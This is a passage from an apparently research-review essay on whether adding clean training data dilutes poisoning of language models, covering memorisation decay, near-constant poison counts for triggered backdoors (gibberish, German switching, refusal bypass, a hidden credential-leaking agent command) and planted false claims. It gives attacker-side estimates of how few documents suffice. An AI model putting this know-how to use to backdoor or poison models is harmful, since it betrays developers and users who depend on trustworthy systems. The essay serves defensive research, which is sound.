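The later text also has to be new. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, forgetting stalled before it was complete. Repeating a small corpus is therefore a poor substitute for a larger one.

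Keeping some of the old corpus in later training may also slow forgetting. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares Comma, an open model, with a successor that continued its training on a mixture, one third of which came from Comma's original corpus. When prompted with the openings of documents from that corpus, Comma reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from it in 13.6% of outputs, and the successor still did so in 11.4%.

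One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ, and the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks by the same factor. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, the contribution falls by 0.003% per step. Half of it is gone after about 23,000 steps and 99% after about 153,000.

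Bordt and colleagues calculated this shrinkage for large training runs. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the direct contribution of the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. The same was true of the first 10% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, if Meta used a typical weight decay setting. In their experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation implies, and some forgetting occurred even without weight decay. Early text can still affect the model indirectly, because it changes how later training proceeds.

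Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training, but this is of little use against poison, because a developer who could identify the poison would delete it. Developers usually shuffle the corpus, so about 64 of 256 copies of a text will fall in the last quarter of training. Experiments that insert text only early in training and then measure how much the model forgets are therefore more favourable to the dilution argument than ordinary pretraining is.

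Spacing may even help a text survive. When Bordt and colleagues scattered the copies at random, the models gained most from questions whose copies happened to be spread evenly through training, even compared with those whose copies fell mainly near the end. Random scattering produces only mild clustering, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the last-quarter result in Hubble, where every copy fell within the final 25 billion tokens.

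### Tokens per parameter

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how the developer uses the extra data. Bordt and colleagues first kept the model at 124 million parameters and trained it for longer, with the copies scattered throughout training. Twelve copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the compute-optimal amount.

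They then let the model grow with the corpus, giving each model the compute-optimal amount of text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 points | 25.2 points |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 points | 32.1 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |

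From the first row to the last, the corpus grew 13-fold and each question's share of it fell to a thirteenth, yet the effect of the copies more than doubled. The effect stopped growing between the two largest models, but there is no sign here of the reduction that proportionality predicts.

Storage capacity offers a partial explanation for this forgetting. A model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter and trains on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter has 0.18 bits of storage per training token, whatever its size. A larger corpus therefore reduces the storage available per token only if it grows faster than the model.

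Experiments with OLMo models suggest a similar rule for the speed of forgetting. Bordt and colleagues took partly trained OLMo models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, showed them benchmark questions four times, and then continued training on ordinary text. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on these questions rose by 17 percentage points on average, but it lost 87% of this gain over the next 25,000 gradient steps. This model has 5.9 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much clean text to forget the same thing.

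OLMo-7B trained on 17.5 times the compute-optimal amount of text for its size, and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times, so conditions in such models favour forgetting more than those in the compute-optimal runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk scattered copies through a run that used seven times the compute-optimal amount. Four copies raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19 points.

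### The critical mixing ratio

For some kinds of text, dilution can reduce what a model learns much more than proportionally. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures of invented biographies and web text, varying the biographies' share. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as a birth city and an employer, and its wording changed from one appearance to the next. They then asked the models to complete sentences about these people. Below a certain share, called the critical mixing ratio, the models learned almost nothing about the people, and above it they learned quickly.

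Their results for a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies show the threshold. At roughly 100 tokens each, one pass through the biographies takes 128 million tokens. In a run of 32 billion tokens, a share of 30% therefore shows the model each biography about 75 times, and a share of 40% about 100 times:

| Training tokens | Share of biographies | Appearances of each | Average gap between appearances | Accuracy |
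|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 30% | 75 | 430 million tokens | near zero |
| 32 billion | 40% | 100 | 320 million tokens | 80% |
| 128 billion | 20% | 200 | 640 million tokens | near zero |

A fixed number of copies does not guarantee that a model learns a biography. In the longest run, the model saw each biography twice as many times as in the successful run but still learned almost nothing, because the appearances were twice as far apart. In a smaller model with 70 million parameters, even 3,000 appearances had almost no effect at a share of 20%.

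Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a packing problem. A model with limited storage does best to use each bit where it most reduces the average prediction error. A bit used on a fact helps only when that fact comes up, so its value is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the corpus. A bit used on general web text helps a little in many places. Below a certain frequency, a fact is worth less than general text, so the model does best to use no storage on that fact. All the biographies were equally frequent, so they crossed this threshold almost together.

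For example, suppose one more bit of a model's capacity, used on web text, reduces prediction error by one billionth of a bit per token. Used on a fact, it saves a whole bit each time the fact appears, so the fact is worth storing if it appears more than once per billion tokens. A thousand copies in 500 billion tokens are enough, because the fact then appears once per 500 million tokens. If the developer quadruples the corpus to 2 trillion tokens without adding copies, the fact appears only once per 2 billion tokens and is no longer worth storing.

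That calculation keeps the model's size constant. A larger model has already learned the most useful general patterns, so using an extra bit of capacity on web text reduces its loss by less, and the frequency a fact needs to be learned falls. If the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *M^(−α)*, the value of one more bit falls as *M^(−(α+1))*, and so does this threshold frequency. In experiments with biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.15 for the threshold. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn a fact that is about 14 times as rare. If its corpus is also ten times as large, a fixed number of copies becomes only ten times as rare, so the number of copies needed falls by about 30%. The estimate is rough, but it agrees in direction with the compute-optimal results of Bordt and colleagues.

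The threshold of 30–40% is so high because the model had 1.28 million separate biographies to learn, so it does not mark a safe level of poison. Gu and colleagues argue that whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears. Their experiments with smaller sets support this. When they kept a random half of the biographies without changing the total share, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. A single 100-token biography that appears once every 320 million tokens makes up only 0.00003% of a corpus, so an attacker planting one false fact would have a much easier task than the researchers did.

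Bordt and Pawelczyk set a slowly rising target for how well their 1.5-billion-parameter model should know four fictional texts. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm tested the model and added more or fewer paraphrases of the texts to keep it near the target. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 0.003% of the training data for each text. The figure is only a rough guide to the minimum needed, because the target kept rising and the algorithm often overshot or undershot it.

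### What these experiments leave untested

Most of the inserted texts were unrelated to one another. Memorising one Hubble biography does little to help a model memorise the next, so each competes for storage separately. Poisoned documents, by contrast, can reinforce one another because they can all teach the same response. Gu and colleagues did include a task of this type, using many worked examples to teach a model to calculate the slope of a line, and they found a threshold there too. But nobody has shown that this threshold predicts the one for teaching a model a simple response to a rare phrase.

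Nobody designed the benchmark questions or book passages to persist, and small design choices can matter a good deal. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that appending a rare token to chat logs made them easier to detect afterwards than appending a randomly chosen one. Bordt and colleagues also warn that models may forget random strings or unique identifiers at a different rate from benchmark questions.

Varied wording can also help a model learn personal details. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. When there were many versions of each biography, this model was better than the one trained on exact copies at picking out personal details from the name alone. A test that measures only recitation would underestimate what such a model has learned.

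A model can also fail a memorisation test and still retain the information. The Hubble models could not produce a person's identification number when prompted with the name alone, but they could when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Wei and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as lower bounds on memorisation.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model forgot much of what it had learned from the benchmark questions inserted into its training data, but in the same training run it acquired a backdoor that made it repeat its prompt when a trigger appeared. The comparison is uneven, because the poisoned text made up about 0.1% of the training data, far more than any single question. The trigger probably also helped the backdoor persist, because clean text that never contains the trigger may not overwrite the response.

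## Triggered behaviour: why a fixed number of documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors using shares of poisoned data up to 600 times smaller than the share in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run. They found that the number of poisoned documents a simple backdoor needs barely changes as the corpus grows. This is the strongest evidence against the dilution argument, but it comes from a fairly narrow range of training conditions, and other backdoors need very different numbers of poisoned documents.

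### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the compute-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and corpus size, with 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained each combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

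The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger, which researchers can test for during pretraining or as soon as it ends. A backdoor that makes an assistant answer dangerous questions is harder to test at that stage, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them.

Souly and colleagues tested each model by having it continue 300 passages of ordinary text, once with the trigger appended and once without. They compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

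The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked in every model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked even though the poisoned share of the largest corpus was 43 times smaller than that of the smallest.

The models also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training. Halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents, a model has been trained on about 250 of them, whether it has also processed 3 billion or 130 billion tokens of clean text. The results for different models overlapped throughout training in the 500-document runs, but were more scattered in the runs with 250.

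### How much growth the runs rule out

These results rule out a requirement proportional to corpus size, but the number of documents needed could still rise more slowly. If every model needs more than 100 documents and no more than 250, the requirement can differ between models by a factor of at most 2.5. The corpus grew almost 22-fold between the compute-optimal runs with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A proportional requirement would have grown by the same factor, and one that followed the square root of corpus size would have grown 4.7-fold. Both increases are too large, but a requirement that doubled with each tenfold increase in text would fit, or very nearly.

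The runs that vary the clean data but keep model size fixed are compatible with even faster growth in the number of injected documents needed. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, a fourfold range. If the number needed were proportional to the clean data, it would quadruple over that range, which the results rule out. They can't rule out growth with the square root of the clean data, which would only double the number, because 100 documents failed and 250, or 2.5 times as many, succeeded.

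The learning curves are better evidence. If one model needed 120 documents and another 240, the first would acquire the backdoor about a quarter of the way through a run with 500 documents, and the second about halfway through. Souly and colleagues saw no such consistent delay in the runs with more clean data. With three seeds per setting, they could have missed a small delay, so "near-constant", the word in their title, is about as strong a claim as the data support.

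### Language switching in Pythia

Gibberish is a crude behaviour to plant, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training and everything needed to resume from them. This let the researchers insert poisoned data partway through pretraining without doing a full training run.

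One set of experiments resumed training at the halfway point for 300 steps, with poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At a lower share, the model took longer to see a given number of them and saw much more clean text along the way, but the attack did not need noticeably more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

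Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples in total when these were concentrated in fewer, denser batches. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing had little effect. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so a poisoned batch contained 512 poisoned examples at 50% and about 102 at 10%. The same number of poisoned examples therefore produced five times as many poisoned gradient steps at the lower density. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of these steps to learn the behaviour. In a real corpus, a few hundred scattered poisoned documents would rarely share a batch, so the number of documents and the number of poisoned steps would be almost the same.

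One experiment tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison. It took Pythia checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training batches, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first. But four batches contain more than 4,000 poisoned examples, so the experiment shows that a model near the end of pretraining still learns a backdoor easily from concentrated poison, not that it would learn one as easily from a few hundred poisoned documents scattered among billions.

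Later training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues trained the last of these checkpoints on five poisoned batches, then finished the original training schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. At that rate, going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps lowers the success rate only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

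The speed of the decline also depended on how the poison was mixed in. Three mixtures produced almost perfect success at first, but the success rate then fell differently for each. For one mixture, it fell faster initially than for another but was higher after 3,000 steps. The paper does not derive a rule from these three cases.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test a much wider range of clean-data amounts on a model of fixed size. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The training sets combined ordinary instructions with two equally large groups of harmful requests: one paired with refusals, and one containing the trigger and paired with harmful answers. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000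 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and found the same pattern, although this model needed more poisoned examples. They also gave it the German backdoor. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

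To describe the trend, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for simple formulas that fit the data. For the Llama runs, with β poisoned examples in a training set of *n*, the search produced

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β).

The quantity 0.86^β shrinks by 14% with every additional poisoned example. As it approaches zero, the term containing *n* approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%. A larger *n* lowers the success rate, but only through log *n*. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows that the success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^β × log *n* stays the same.

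This makes it easy to work out how much more poison an attacker needs if the training set grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples:

1. The base-10 logarithm of *n* rises from 3 to 5, a factor of 5/3.
2. To compensate, 0.86^β has to fall to 3/5 of its former value.
3. If *d* is the number of extra poisoned examples, then 0.86^*d* = 0.6, which gives *d* ≈ 3.4.

Four more poisoned examples would therefore offset 99,000 additional training examples. If about 30 were enough before, proportionality would require about 3,000 for the larger training set, while the formula requires 34. Solving the formula for β gives an expression that grows with log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the training set, so it increases without limit but extremely slowly. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo's German backdoor, (2/*n*)^(0.9^β), implies about five more poisoned examples for the same hundredfold increase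 in training data.

The exact form of the formula is not very reliable. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit equally well over this range, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can make the search return a different one. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the runs needed 50 to 90. It seems to describe the weak effect of clean data better than the number of examples required. For the Pythia runs, the search returned a formula that does not include dataset size.

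The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect than clean data. In GPT-3.5-turbo, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The order of the data also mattered a lot. The results above all come from shuffled training sets. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. A similar number of clean examples had made hardly any difference when shuffled in with the poison. Clean data can evidently remove a backdoor gradually if the model sees no more poison, but in a shuffled set new poisoned examples keep reinforcing it until training ends.

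Clean data that came before the poison also gave the model some protection. When all the poison came at the end of fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to create a backdoor but 20 were not, although 20 at the beginning had left one. Fewer poisoned examples were needed when less clean training came first. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this effect.

### Other backdoors need other counts

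The figure of 250 documents is not universal. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and results for other behaviours range from a few dozen examples to many thousands of documents.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models to reply with one word of agreement when a harmful request contained a trigger. It took only about 50 poisoned examples, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

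A more complicated behaviour needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent that carries out computer tasks by issuing commands. They trained it to add a hidden command that leaks the user's credentials under a certain condition, while still doing the requested work. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181, across 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

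No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. With the least clean data, 750 examples made up 49% of the training set, a share no attacker could reach in a web-scale dataset. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. It tracked the share of poisoned examples less closely. The backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a share of 35–45%.

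Even above the threshold, the outcome depended partly on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their seed, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The final training loss was almost the same in all four, so a developer could not have used it to tell which runs had picked up the backdoor.

The sweep is good evidence that a large share of poisoned examples cannot make up for having too few of them, but it is weaker evidence that adding clean data does not weaken the planted behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. They also trained for two passes through each dataset, so runs with more clean examples had more gradient steps. They ran the sweep on only one model with one planted behaviour.

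In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful command during pretraining and tested the models after post-training had turned them into agents. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0.0%, even though they counted a prompt as a success if one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the rate was 0.6% for the 600-million-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, each trained on a corpus that was compute-optimal for its size.

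These were single runs, so the jump in the middle may be chance. The models with low rates may never have learned the behaviour, or they may have lost it in post-training.

| Planted behaviour | Stage of the poison | Range of clean data | Poison count needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to harmful requests (Tan and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total | about 50 |
| Switching to German, GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total | 50 to 90 |
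| Writing gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 |
| Adding a hidden command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 examples | at least 750, often 1,000 or more |
| Issuing a harmful command, tested after post-training (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 15 to 100 billion tokens | more than 250; success still low at 50,000 |

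The number of documents needed can be nearly constant for each behaviour and still differ enormously between behaviours. It seems to rise with the difficulty of the behaviour, but this is only an impression, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human preference judgements that developers use to train assistants. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, they could not create a backdoor that worked on every kind of request when less than about 5% of those judgements were poisoned. This may be a real exception, in which the share of poisoned examples matters rather than the number. But 5% of any one dataset is also a specific number of examples, so only a comparison between datasets of different sizes could show which matters.

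### Why the count might stay constant

The usual explanation, as in Manoj and Blum's theorem, is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does not contradict the planted rule. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) argues that the easiest way for the model to reduce its error on poisoned examples is then to learn a shortcut from the trigger to the planted response.

This is still conjecture for language models. A direct test would add ordinary documents that contain the trigger followed by normal text, and check whether installing the backdoor takes more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text but not how often the trigger occurred in it.

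In the Pythia experiments, after concentrated poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected most of these false alarms, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. This hints that clean text may correct a model's behaviour faster the more that behaviour overlaps with ordinary language.

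This explanation is incomplete, though, because the response to the real trigger did fade. Clean text that never contains the trigger can still change parameters that the backdoor relies on, and weight decay shrinks all of them. Clean training therefore weakens the backdoor a little, and at some point the amount of clean text should begin to matter.

In the compute-optimal runs, the growth in model size might hide such an effect. The runs at half and double the usual amount of text are evidence against a strong hidden effect, because the results barely changed while model size stayed fixed. However, those runs cover only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

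The evidence that larger models need fewer poisoned examples is mixed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues saw little difference between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

*ToxScreen* (2026) found no regular relationship between model size and vulnerability to backdoors across models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that switches off refusals worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion and below. One that slants the sentiment of the model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model to the refusal backdoor but unusually resistant to one that makes a model misclassify text.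 These results don't vary smoothly with model size, so the type of model and its earlier training probably matter as well.

The idea that a model needs a minimum number of poisoned gradient steps has somewhat better support. It would explain why each poisoned document has less effect when many are packed into the same batch. It also fits the effect of the learning rate, since a model should need fewer steps if each one is larger. But Souly and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and they did not vary the number of steps while holding everything else constant.

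If all three ideas are right, each poisoned step strengthens the link between trigger and response, clean steps weaken it very little, and the backdoor appears once the link is strong enough. The number of poisoned steps needed, and therefore of poisoned documents, would then depend on the behaviour, the model and the learning rate, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

### Why memorised text seems to follow a different rule

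In the Hubble experiments and in the work of Bordt and colleagues, adding clean data clearly weakened a model's memory of inserted text. These results conflict less than they appear to with the finding that a fixed number of documents can be enough to instil a triggered behaviour, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect dilution.

First, the dilution and backdoor results overlap little in the number of copies. Dilution was easiest to see for texts that appeared a few times or a few dozen times. At 256 copies, either of the two Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens could still be used to distinguish inserted book passages from omitted ones almost perfectly. Souly and colleagues did not test fewer than 100 documents, and at 100 the backdoor failed.

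Unlike the separate passages and biographies, the poisoned documents also all teach the same rule, which could matter under Gu and colleagues' packing argument. In the earlier example, a stored bit that saves one bit of prediction error per appearance is worth keeping if the fact appears more than once per billion tokens. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to store but saves 1,000 bits of error in every poisoned document, because it improves the model's predictions across a long stretch of otherwise hard-to-predict text. Each stored bit then saves ten bits per appearance, so the rule is worth keeping if it appears more than once per 10 billion tokens.

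With these invented numbers and a fixed model size, 250 documents would be enough only in a corpus of up to 2.5 trillion tokens. A simple rule could therefore survive far more dilution than a passage of text, but still have a limit. Nobody has measured the real values for a backdoor.

Scoring a backdoor as pass or fail can also hide a gradual decline. Perplexity increases of 200 and 60 both count as a working backdoor, whereas a drop of a few percentage points is visible when the measure is accuracy on memorised questions. This probably matters little in the pretraining runs, because Souly and colleagues also published the perplexities, which were similar across models.

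The largest difference is in how much clean text each model received for its size:

| Experiment | Model size | Training text, relative to compute-optimal | Effect of more clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, main runs (Souly and colleagues) | grows with corpus | 1× | little or none |
| Backdoor, 600 million and 2 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | fixed | 0.5× to 2× | little or none |
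| Benchmark questions (Bordt and colleagues) | grows with corpus | 1× | none; gain from 12 copies roughly doubles |
| Benchmark questions, 124 million parameters (Bordt and colleagues) | fixed | 2× to 15× | gain from 12 copies disappears |
| Inserted texts, 8 billion parameters (Hubble) | fixed | 0.6× to 3× | weaker memorisation |

When the model grows with the corpus, a fixed number of copies keeps its effect, for both backdoors and benchmark questions. The main result of Souly and colleagues is therefore less specific to backdoors than it first seems. The backdoor runs from scratch stopped at twice the compute-optimal amount of text, far short of the 15 times at which Bordt and colleagues' benchmark questions had no detectable effect.

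The table also shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble models cover a range of relative data sizes not much wider than that of the half-to-double runs, yet more clean text still weakened their memory of many inserted texts. Some of the difference must have another cause, perhaps the lower numbers of copies or the advantage of a single shared rule.

The length of training may matter too. The weight decay settings from the earlier example remove 0.003% of an update's direct contribution at each step. Poison spread evenly over 23,000 steps would then keep 72% of its direct contribution on average, and poison spread over 230,000 steps would keep 14%. By this measure, 250 documents would have the same remaining effect as 181 documents seen at the very end of the shorter run, or 36 at the very end of the longer one. This calculation treats learning as a simple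 sum of updates, which it is not, and developers often use larger batches for larger corpora, which limits the number of steps. Still, the number of poisoned documents needed, though constant over the tested range, may rise in a run ten times as long.

### The missing experiment

No published pretraining experiment seems to have kept both the model and the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the clean text far beyond twice the compute-optimal amount. The fine-tuning runs varied clean data a hundredfold at a fixed model size, but they started from an already trained model and took far fewer steps. In a run with several times the compute-optimal amount of text, the model learned Bordt and Pawelczyk's backdoor, but there was no shorter run with the same number of poisoned documents to compare it with.

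The experiment would not need much computation. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 240 billion tokens, 20 times the compute-optimal amount, would take about 4% as much computation as one of the 13-billion-parameter runs that Souly and colleagues already completed, because the computation used in pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

A useful version would try several poison counts between 100 and 500, to detect a doubling of the requirement. It would also insert ordinary passages for the model to memorise, repeating each as many times as there are poisoned documents, to compare the two kinds of learning in the same model. In some runs, clean documents would contain the trigger followed by normal text. If the backdoor still needed about 250 documents at 20 times the usual amount of clean text, but needed many more once clean documents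 contained the trigger, that would strongly support the explanation that a fixed number is enough because clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. If adding clean text without the trigger raised the requirement, dilution would work against backdoors, at least in small models that train for a very long time.

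## False claims and slanted preferences: competition from other text on the subject

Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the wording of a false claim is common in clean text. To plant the claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, an attacker has to use the drug's name and ordinary medical language, which also appear in accurate warnings against taking it while pregnant. Clean text can therefore weaken a false claim directly, but mostly when it covers the same subject.

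### Why the topic share matters

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accurate documents on a rare drug, all of which warn against taking it in pregnancy, and an attacker adds 500 that recommend it. At the point where each document gives its advice, the model has to predict which advice comes next. If it gives the false advice a probability *p*, its total loss at these points is

−500 log *p* − 1,000 log(1 − *p*).

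Suppose 500 documents make a false claim and 1,000 make the true one. The training loss is lowest when *p*, the probability the model gives the false claim, is 500/1,500, or one third. With *F* false and *T* true documents, the best prediction is *F*/(*F* + *T*), the false documents' share of text on the topic. A document about football or tax law adds a term to the loss that does not contain *p*, so trillions of tokens of such text leave the best prediction at one third.

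The content of the added text therefore matters more than the amount. Doubling the corpus with more of the same mix would add another 1,000 accurate documents on the drug and cut the topic share to 20%. Doubling it with source code and court records would make the corpus more diverse but leave the topic share at 33%. In both cases, the poison's share of the whole corpus would halve. Reducing the false advice to 1% of the text on the drug would take 49,500 accurate documents, and there may not be that many for a rare drug.

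The calculation assumes that the model has no other relevant information. In practice, the model might learn that a certain kind of website gives the false advice, or its knowledge of general pharmacology might make one answer more likely. Broad, diverse text could therefore help indirectly.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour correct answers when false ones are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matches frequencies should give the correct solution half the probability.

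When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 44–49%, and differences in length explained most of the shortfall from 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model gave it 59%. Training partly filtered out random errors but mostly did not filter out consistent ones, which are the kind an attacker would plant. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the largest model gave the correct solution 56%.

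### Changing what a model already knows

Most false claims concern subjects that a model already has some information about. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the fraction of statements that were false. The new corpus contained only these statements, so the poison share and the topic share were the same.

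When 10% of the statements on a topic were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. Typically, another 25–35% of responses matched neither the true nor the false answer. Excluding those, the false answer made up very roughly 7–14% of responses when 10% of the statements were false, and 36–51% when half were. These figures are close to the proportions of false statements on the topic, even though the models had already learned the true answers in their original pretraining.

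Earlier learning gave less protection than one might expect. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones, the opposite of what one would expect if extensive earlier coverage made a fact harder to overwrite. Recent text on a subject may outweigh older text.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared the effects of related and unrelated clean text. They trained models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals, then continued training without those statements. After 2,048 updates on text that left out the affected countries, the models began their answers with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. This was a short period of training compared with the billions of tokens over which Bordt and colleagues' benchmark questions faded. Training on true statements about the same countries did suppress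 the false answers.

Training on accurate text about the subject can leave some damage in place that direct questions don't reveal. Tian and Rizoiu used a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, based only on the model's yes-or-no answers. Models that had learned false capitals and were then corrected preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their answers led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Unpoisoned models with the same extra training reached 88.4%.

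The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would in a web corpus. In that case, the poisoned models' accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7% during correction, and in some comparisons the unpoisoned models did worse than the poisoned ones.

A model can also retain a false claim after losing its details. In 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of training text, and prompted them for summaries and briefings on the fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after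 training on corrected posts.

Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. When asked directly how many people faced charges, the models gave that number in 22 of 48 replies early in training and 3 of 48 at the end, but they never returned to the true figure of 24. Most of the final replies still gave a number above 50, as did many replies after neutral training. A researcher using a test of memorised wording, like those in the Hubble experiments, might therefore conclude that dilution had removed a claim when the model still held a vaguer version of it.

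The number of documents needed to plant a false claim depends on how plausible it is. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. The models typically began to answer as if the claim were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible claims needed more.

Implanting an implausible fact also required more varied documents. Using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same number of training steps, made little difference when the fact was plausible. For one implausible fact, it reduced the rate of false answers to open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. This fits the idea that general knowledge offers some protection, but the documents are easy to generate.

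### Preferences between companies

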